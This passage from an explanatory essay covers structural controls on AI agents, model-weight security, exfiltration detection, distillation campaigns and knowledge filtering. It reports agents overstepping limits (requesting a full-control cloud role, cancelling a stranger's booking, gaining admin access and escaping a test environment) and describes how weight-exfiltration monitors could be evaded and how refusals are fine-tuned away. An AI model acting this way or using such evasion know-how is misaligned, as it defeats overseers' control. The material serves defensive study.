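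Auto mode also seems to do better than manual approval in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

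There are some actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. This rule is stricter than its other instructions, but it still depends on a model to recognise the action.

### Writing and checking a fixed rule

With a fixed rule, someone decides in advance and ordinary software applies the decision. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules that specify which tools an agent may call and with what details, such as the recipient of a message. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from alice@gmail.com, and the list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack. The policy, in words, would be:

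- The agent may search for the email from that address with the subject "TODOs for the week".
- It may look up the user's Slack account.
- It may read the 20 most recent emails.
- It may send Slack messages, but only to the account "alice".
- It may do nothing else.

The software first checks the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any action that no rule covers. If the agent tried to delete an email, it would get an error message. Compaction could not remove this protection, because the policy is stored outside the conversation.

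The agent cannot know what the to-do list requires until it reads it, so the policy has to change during the task. A language model drafts the first policy and proposes updates. A program called an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then looks for any action that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If A(P) is the set of actions that the old policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one allows, the update takes effect automatically only if

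A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A human needs to approve updates that add permissions, such as a new tool that sends email, but not updates that only narrow them, such as restricting Slack messages from any recipient to "alice". Only 6% of updates in the tests added permissions, so the approver has far fewer decisions to make than if every step needed approval.

Progent cut successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. But in that test the software automatically approved every added permission, so the result mostly reflects how well the model drafted the rules. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, no attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues tested only planted instructions. The rules would also block a forbidden action that an agent took by mistake, but the tests did not measure how many of an agent's mistakes would break the rules.

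### Separating the proposer from the approver

Rules on tool calls work less well when a tool accepts any command as free text, because there are many ways to write the same deletion. Jing's study measured this problem in a system based on separation of duties, the accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. A planner proposes each action, a gate applies fixed rules to it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records. The test used 117 harmful commands, disguised as if the agent were trying to evade the rules.

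| Design | Harmful commands permitted | Legitimate tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full separation of duties | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full separation plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A rule that checks the text of a command can fail to protect a folder if the command abbreviates the folder's name or deletes the files through a Python program. The sandbox blocks the operation itself, however the agent writes the command. A read-only database login also does this, and would have been more reliable in Lemkin's case than a rule that searched commands for the word "delete".

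The sandbox also caused all the denials of legitimate tasks, which affected 6 of 54. The gate allowed writing in some folders that the sandbox protected, so giving both the same list of writable folders should avoid some of these denials.

The study has one author and used one computer, and the 7.7% comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it (7.6%) took effect. The rates are similar, but these were not the commands the model had predicted. One deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the sandbox did not block deletions on a different disk volume.

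In early versions, an agent could also get around approvals by changing a file after it was approved or by reusing an old approval. To prevent this, Jing tied each approval to the file's exact contents and made it valid only once. Rechecking the contents just before execution raised the share of such attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing also cites a warning that separation of duties fails if agents can approve one another's requests.

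### Which service, and on whose behalf?

Credentials can limit an agent in a similar way if they are scoped to particular operations and resources or expire after a set time. The token in the PocketOS case was not short-lived, and according to Railway (2026) it covered the whole account. A token limited to a test project could not have deleted the live database. An expiry date would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it, because the deletion took a single request.

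The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) recommends issuing credentials for each task and revoking them when the task ends. If an agent delegates work to another, the second agent should never receive more authority than the first. An agent also should not choose its own credentials. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

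Even a narrow credential can fail to specify whose property the agent may affect. In August 2026 an Australian man named Andrew asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list (Axios, *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, 2026). The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

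The booking system accepted the agent's request, so the agent did not have to break out of a sandbox. CoSAI explains that the agent's permissions specified which function it could call, but not whose reservation it could cancel. The gym should have checked that each booking belonged to the customer cancelling it. Until it did, the agent's developer could have added a rule allowing cancellations only for booking numbers on Andrew's own list.

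### When a permitted action is still wrong

Suppose a shop lets an agent refund up to $100 per order, once only, to the card used for payment. A customer with two recent orders writes that "the lamp" arrived broken, and both orders include a lamp. The agent could refund the wrong order, or refund a lamp that isn't broken, without violating any of these rules. The shop could add a rule that the item must be broken, but something would then have to judge whether it is from the customer's message and perhaps a photograph.

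Users' requests to coding agents can be just as ambiguous. One user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. A rule could restrict the agent to jobs the user owns, but if he owns three, the rule would not settle which one he meant. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot prevent harm done within the permissions a task needs, such as when a seller tricks an agent into favouring its product over other valid choices.

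Rules can still limit the cost of bad judgement. If the shop allows at most 50 refunds a day, it can lose no more than $5,000 before someone reviews them. Holding each refund for a day would make mistakes reversible, although honest customers would have to wait. A second model could compare each refund with the customer's messages and flag doubtful ones for a person. If it flagged one in 50, that person would have one case a day to read carefully, and the other 49 would depend on the two models' judgement.

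## How can model weights be kept from being stolen?

Limits on an agent's tools work only on computers that the developer controls. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without its permission rules or monitors, and can retrain away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copy. Training the model to behave well cannot stop an employee from copying the file, because copying it does not involve running the model. Weight security is therefore the clearest case for structural controls, at least for developers who keep their weights private.

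### Who might take them

An outsider might break in and steal the weights to sell them. An insider might copy them for money or under threat. A state can hire both kinds of people, and may also be able to tamper with hardware. A model working as an agent inside the company could also try to send its own weights to an outside server.

The model's behaviour matters in the last case and when an outsider works through one of the company's agents, for example by hiding instructions in a bug report. During the July 2026 incident that ended at Hugging Face, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They were mainly trying to pass a test, but an agent trying to copy its weights could use the same kind of access. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and is tightening access to weights generally.

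Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company uses its models to check code changes and find vulnerabilities in its own software. This probably makes the software safer. But a model could leave a vulnerability unreported and later use it to escape, so a barrier built with its help depends partly on its behaviour unless someone else checks the work.

### RAND's five security levels

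Most current targets come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise them roughly as follows:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
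|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. A developer has to defend against all of them because a thief needs only one. Having no known thefts is also weak evidence that a company has reached SL5, because the best thieves may leave no trace.

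SL5 was still a goal in 2026. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May of that year, set out requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand such attackers. Nobody states publicly how secure the laboratories are, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, offers a personal estimate. The speaker also mentions that some researchers still keep weights on their laptops.

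The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both address model security, but neither names a RAND level. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

### Fewer copies, two approvals and protected hardware

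The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies of the weights. Suppose each computer that stores them has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others. With 50 computers, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is 39%, and with three it is 3%. Copies on laptops and in old backups are the obvious ones to remove.

A popular service still needs the weights on thousands of servers. The company can encrypt the stored copies and release the key only to hardware that proves it is running approved software. This is confidential computing again, but here it protects the company's secret instead of the user's. The company's physical access to the servers matters less here because it has no reason to steal its own weights, but physical access becomes a risk again if the servers are in another company's building.

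Requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights makes theft by insiders less likely. Suppose 200 employees can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is 18%. If the software requires two-person approval, a theft needs two willing employees. The chance that there are at least two is 1.7%, and they would also have to find each other.

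A thief could instead deceive the second person, who may approve without looking, as most users of coding agents do. Requests to copy weights should be rare enough for someone to read each one properly. Changes to the approval software also need two people's approval, or one administrator could switch the rule off. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted two-person approval for its weights, along with early limits on outbound data.

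These controls suit weights because a company can keep the weights in a few places. A follow-up report by RAND covers the know-how behind a model, which exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads and is much harder to contain. But a rival with the know-how still has to pay for the computing power to train a model, a cost that stealing the weights avoids.

### Limits on outbound data

An attacker who gets past all this still has to move the file out. Capacity limits, which hardly protect a short key, work better for weights because the file is so large. If the weights take up a terabyte and the only way out carries 100 kilobytes a second, copying them takes about 116 days, which gives the company time to notice. The attacker could cut this to 29 days by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

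A single limit on all outbound data does not work for a popular service. If customers receive a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the limit must allow at least four terabytes a day. At that rate, one terabyte of model weights could be copied out in six hours.

The company therefore has to limit each path separately. An administrator's connection needs little capacity, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second might be generous. The answers to customers need far more in total, but if 10,000 servers share the work equally, each sends only 400 megabytes a day and can be limited to that amount. A thief who controls one server and stays within the limit needs 2,500 days to copy the weights, even if stolen data replaces every answer, but one who controls all 10,000 needs only six hours.

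### Checking that the answers are genuine

The company cannot close the path that carries answers to customers. An attacker who controls the servers could hide the weights in those answers by choosing between equally plausible words, so the text would still read normally. Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to detect this.

The software that runs a model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer. The check has three steps.

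1. A gateway between the servers and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model recalculates a random sample of the answers.
3. Staff investigate any answer that differs too much from the recalculation.

The two versions do not always match, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change how they are rounded. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could change for this reason. If the attacker can choose between two options at each of those tokens and nowhere else, each choice hides one bit, which gives an average of 0.02 bits per token.

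For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that their check would cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. Stealing a terabyte of weights through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of about one. By then the company may have replaced the model with a better one.

The check works only if nobody can tamper with the logs or the checking server, or predict which answers it will sample, and if the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as signals sent through timing. It also would not catch a model that hid its own weights in its answers as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would write the same answers. Such a model would first have to read its weights file, so the company should keep that file out of reach of the model's tools.

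False alarms are a practical problem. The 2025 paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 1%, while its main text gives 0.01%. Even the lower rate would produce about seven false alarms in 70,000 tokens, or roughly 250 answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 rule labelled dangerous. Honest servers set off the alarm in at least 98% of runs of 250 answers. The alarm also missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed. This comparison is a little harsh because the 2025 paper left open how to combine the results for separate tokens, but a company would have to settle that before using the method.

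Their own method adds up evidence over many answers. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor could start a score at 1, multiply it by 5.5 after each answer with such a mismatch, and halve it after each answer without one. On honest traffic the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score does not grow on average. If an attacker makes mismatches more common, it tends to rise, and the monitor raises an alarm at 200. The full method averages seven such scores, which cover mismatches that are progressively harder to explain by rounding. The chance that an honest server ever causes an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts and software stay like those used to measure the normal rate.

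This detection method caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where rounding errors were likely anyway. On one of the four models, such an attacker sent 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection for all 250 answers.

At that rate, sending out a terabyte would take about 260 days, even on a service that sends a trillion tokens a day. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key. The company therefore has to keep the key in hardware that the server's software cannot read.

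### Copying a model through its answers

None of these controls stops a customer from asking questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can use it to acquire much of a model's skill without obtaining the weights. The copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The system has authorised the customer to receive each answer, so a competitor's distillation is a harmful use of granted authority.

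Anthropic has published figures for several campaigns. The Alibaba figures below cover overlapping periods and come from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

| Companies accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
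| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |

Limits on data do little to prevent this. At its peak, the largest campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which at 1,000 tokens per answer would be 0.3% of the traffic of a service that sends a trillion tokens a day. Limits on each account do not solve the problem either, because the 25,000 accounts in the April campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges a day each.

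These attributions come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips, but the US government has made similar accusations. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in September 2026. The Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

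### What detection and terms of service add

A single request may look harmless, such as a typical prompt that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaign because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. But the copiers adapt. One reseller managed over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

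Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. OpenAI shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning and hides the full text. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. But the model still has the full reasoning while it works, so a customer may be able to trick the model into repeating it. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes operators who extracted protected reasoning this way, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

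OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published that November, describes combining training with other safeguards. One of these is structural. If a customer edits an earlier message, the software now drops the hidden reasoning that followed it, so the customer cannot ask about that reasoning under a new pretext. Classifiers also check whether the model is passing its reasoning to an outside tool. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, so hiding it from copiers also removes a safeguard for honest users.

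In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. A 99% cut would have left Alibaba with 1.5 million exchanges, and a 90% cut would have left it with 15 million, nearly as many as the three laboratories in the February disclosure had collected together.

Terms of service are a behavioural commitment by the customer. They give the company grounds to close accounts, and perhaps to sue a copier that a court can reach, but they do not prevent copying. OpenAI closes several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts in coordinated networks each week, according to 凤凰网. Closing an account does not recover the answers already collected through it, and the copier can open another.

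A company could prevent this by keeping its strongest model off the market, but it would lose customers. It could instead sell access only to customers whose identity it has verified. That would make replacement accounts harder to get, though a verified customer could still pass on the model's answers.

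## Should a dangerous ability be removed or refused?

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, whether stolen or published by the developer, can run the model without the developer's external controls. Only safeguards within the weights still apply.

Suppose someone asks three such models how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and none of them explains it. The refusing model has the knowledge but was trained to decline. The unlearned model once had the knowledge too, but its developer trained it further to suppress it. The filtered model never learned it, because its developer removed the relevant texts from its training data.

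| Model | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Refusing | Talk it round, or train away the habit of declining |
| Unlearned | Reawaken knowledge that is mostly still there |
| Filtered | Teach it the subject, which takes texts about the subject |

Training produces all three, but only the filtered model's safeguard is structural, because that model could only guess even if it didn't refuse.

### Why refusals cannot protect open weights

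A modest amount of retraining removes a model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, describes how an adversary could disable some of the model's safety behaviour by fine-tuning it. Safeguards designed to survive retraining have not done much better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred training steps, or adjustments of the weights. Someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, so a safeguard that lasts only a few hundred adds little protection.

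This matters less for a model that customers reach only through the company's service, because they have no access to the weights. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, about a study it led, argues that suppressing knowledge is plausibly effective only in that setting. With open weights, a refusal may still deter casual users, but it cannot guarantee safety against anyone willing to retrain the model.

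### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is meant to remove a dangerous ability rather than train the model to refuse to use it. In a common method called RMU, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity on dangerous text moves towards a random direction, while its activity on other text stays close to what it was. The model then does badly on the dangerous subject and about as well as before on everything else.

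An experiment with languages suggests that a model usually keeps knowledge it has been trained not to show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and tests of their outputs would have found no difference. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it.

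Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Distillation works as a safeguard here because the new model learns only what appears in the old one's outputs.

A developer can therefore unlearn a subject and then distil the result. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting afresh:

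new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The method then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α means more damage, which destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing power. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

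Those results come from small models built for the experiment. On Gemma 2 2B, an existing Google model, the method still slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to using very little text for the repair.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered out a subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on biology that experts consider a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Their filter had two stages.

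1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Ordinary software searched the training data for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it judged to be about the subject.

The full filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the main training data. A milder version used the classifier only in the final phase of training, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

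The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. A model could score 46% on the standard four-option test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss on tests of subjects outside biology.

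To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models protected by earlier methods. One of those methods, an unlearning technique called circuit breaking, quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

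The longest attack ran for 10,000 steps, so the experiments don't show how much more the models could withstand. It took 17 hours on two processors and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. Many attackers could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect the supply of good text to limit attackers more, since the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

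The filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Training models on false information about the subject did not help and often raised their scores.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filters remove some harmless text and miss some of the text they target. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when O'Brien and colleagues' filter is set to catch 98% of the target documents, only 44% of what it removes is about the subject. A looser filter would remove less harmless text, but the model could learn from whatever the filter missed.

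Their alternative builds on Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, who showed that a developer can control which parameters each piece of training text changes. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of a model for biology and trained it on Wikipedia under three rules:

- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as something else trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest learns to manage without them.
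- Unlabelled text changes everything.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved parameters soon specialise, and unlabelled biology text then mostly changes those parameters too. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. The rest of the model learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or less than 1%. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. On Wikipedia, the method needed about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

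This only works if the developer plans for it before training, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to finished models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router picks a few for each token. The method adds eight experts to every layer, trains the model to send hazardous material to them, and then deletes them. A light round of RMU then targets the hazardous knowledge that remains. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the score on the hazardous biology test fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. General knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

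How much of the protection comes from removal varies by model. In Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%. Much of Intern-S2's protection is therefore ordinary unlearning, with its usual weakness.

The retraining result should also be read with caution. After 250 million tokens of general fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's biology score was 42.8% with this method and 78.3% with RMU alone. But Jin and colleagues reattached the added experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. That fairly tests the case of a developer improving a model before publishing it. An outsider would retrain the published model without those experts, so any dangerous knowledge it learned would go directly into the remaining parameters.

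### How much retraining undoes a removal?

The published figures differ enormously. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology until they predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that ability. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) studied medicine, and its target was an unfiltered model's ability to predict medical research papers. Glarou and Jaggi also tested strengthening a filter by adding, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed.

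| Method | Tokens to relearn biology (254 million parameters) | Tokens to relearn medicine (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million, on top of filtering |
| Filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million | Not tested |
| Filtering with suppression during training | Not tested | 2.09 million |

Attackers had to match different baselines, which probably explains much of the gap between the two columns. The intact biology model had been trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, so an attacker had to replace much of that training. The unfiltered medical model had been trained on educational web pages, and a little exposure to the style of research papers may have been enough to match it. Predicting a paper's wording is also easier than knowing its facts, and O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge.

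Even so, the medical result is a reason not to assume that a filter gives a fixed amount of protection. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides another. In the paper's largest model, undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing one that removed individual words and phrases took 13 times as much. The second filter can delete the medical part of a news story and keep the rest.

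Filtering seems to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the word-level filtered model on medical text, and about one thirtieth to match the document-filtered model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. Both teams compared filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size, so the results show a widening gap between the two, not an absolute drop in the larger filtered model's knowledge.

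A filtered model may also still answer questions about the subject removed from its training data. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They therefore trained their models to refuse health questions. The word-level filtered model learned this better than the unfiltered one and refused about twice as often. The document-filtered model learned it badly and also refused many ordinary requests. Refusal is easier to rely on here because it only has to prevent nonsense answers.

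### What developers filter in practice

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. It reused filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, according to the model card. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that OpenAI also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's knowledge of these subjects, which was limited to begin with. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents, scoring 0.96 out of 1,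 made the filter worse when the team added it as a second stage, evidently because real documents differed from the artificial ones.

A developer may not discover such a mistake until it has trained a whole model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists expense, errors and slow feedback as the main obstacles, which may be one reason the practice is still uneven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

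Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) criticizes model cards for often leaving out how much data the developer filtered. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies could certainly filter this way, "and who knows if they do it".

The secrecy could also help censors. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a simple keyword filter can remove a historical event as easily as a pathogen. Someone who tampers with a public dataset could do this to other developers' models without those developers knowing. Users can see when a model refuses to discuss something, but a missing event looks like ordinary ignorance.

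### When the answer is a search away

A model trained on filtered data can still look up what it never learned if it has a web browser. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could have run the same search, so the model adds little. This reply is good when the answer is on one page but weaker when it is scattered across fifty technical papers, because a strong model could find the papers, reconcile them and explain the result to a beginner.

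A company that runs the model itself can filter search results or withhold the browser, which puts the boundary back outside the model. With open weights, users can connect any search tool they like. Filtering an open model's training data therefore protects best when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. This also makes it hard for an attacker to collect text for retraining.

### Knowledge that defenders need

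People who design vaccines need virology, and people who protect networks need to know how attackers break in. If a developer deletes this knowledge from a model for everyone, these users lose it too.

Removable parameters can avoid this problem because one training run yields versions with and without the knowledge. Roland and colleagues took this approach furthest by giving a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The provider could switch on any of 16 combinations for a given customer. A developer using filtering would have to train a separate model for each version.

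The removal was only partial when labels were missing. With half the data unlabelled, switching modules off left the model about as good at predicting text on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering left it about as good as one 85% of the way through. Some of that remaining skill is general command of language, which no method should remove. Roland and colleagues tested only a light attack, which retrained the model on about half a million tokens per subject.

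The model's choices do not affect whether a module is on, so the switch is a structural control. But a customer who lies about why she needs the virology module gets it, and the complete model becomes more valuable to steal.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for models that stay on the company's servers. The company could filter the documents out of the training data and give trusted users a database of them, since filtered models can still use text in their prompts. This may not serve specialists as well. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models use knowledge from their main training better than material added later by fine-tuning, and looking up documents could have similar limits.

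### Deception and hacking are not topics

Filtering suits knowledge that comes from a small set of documents. Nobody can collect all the documents that teach deception, because novels, histories and poker guides contain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text made some models easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs exact facts to help with a weapon, but none to be rude or go along with a bad request.

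Chen and colleagues propose removing from training data any papers that describe how an AI system might cheat or sabotage its developers. This could keep a model from learning specific tricks or how a particular monitoring system works, but the model would still be able to lie.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) sorts examples of the behaviour itself instead of texts about it. A detector flags unwanted behaviour while the model learns by trial and error. The flagged examples change only a removable add-on, at twice the usual strength to compensate for leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method needs a detector that can recognise the behaviour, and successful deception is the hardest to recognise.

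Hacking depends partly on subject knowledge, which can be removed from a model. Jin and colleagues cut Qwen3.5's score on a cybersecurity test from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by less than two points. But the test is multiple-choice, and none of their checks for side effects measured programming. Finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing one. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment used previously unknown flaws, so there were no documents describing them for a filter to remove. If a developer removed the ability to find such flaws, the model would probably no longer be good at programming.

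### Working out what was removed

A model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from what it still has. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice. Small amounts of leftover text can teach a model more than one might expect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 could still produce some basic French, even though filtering had left only scraps of French in its English training documents.

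A model might also recover filtered knowledge by reasoning, which the filtering studies hardly test. They measure how well a model predicts text or answers short questions, which may not show what it could work out over several days with a computer. Filtering has tended to work better in larger models, but this trend may therefore not continue once models can reason their way to what they were never taught.

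The risk that filtered knowledge can be recovered should depend on the kind of knowledge. A model that keeps textbook physics may be able to derive a result that follows from it, but if the result depends on which of a hundred laboratory conditions works, somebody has to do the experiments or find the record of them. Filtering should therefore stay effective longest for practical details like these. Removing the textbook physics as well would protect more, but it would also make the model much less useful to students and engineers.

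To find out whether a removed ability is really gone, a developer has to give the model time, tools and related texts, and see whether it can recover the ability. An engineer can confirm that an assistant has no email tool by reading its list of tools, but there is no such list of what a model knows. The evidence that an ability is gone is therefore that attempts to recover it have failed, and a stronger attempt may succeed.

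## How should structural controls and trained behaviour be combined?

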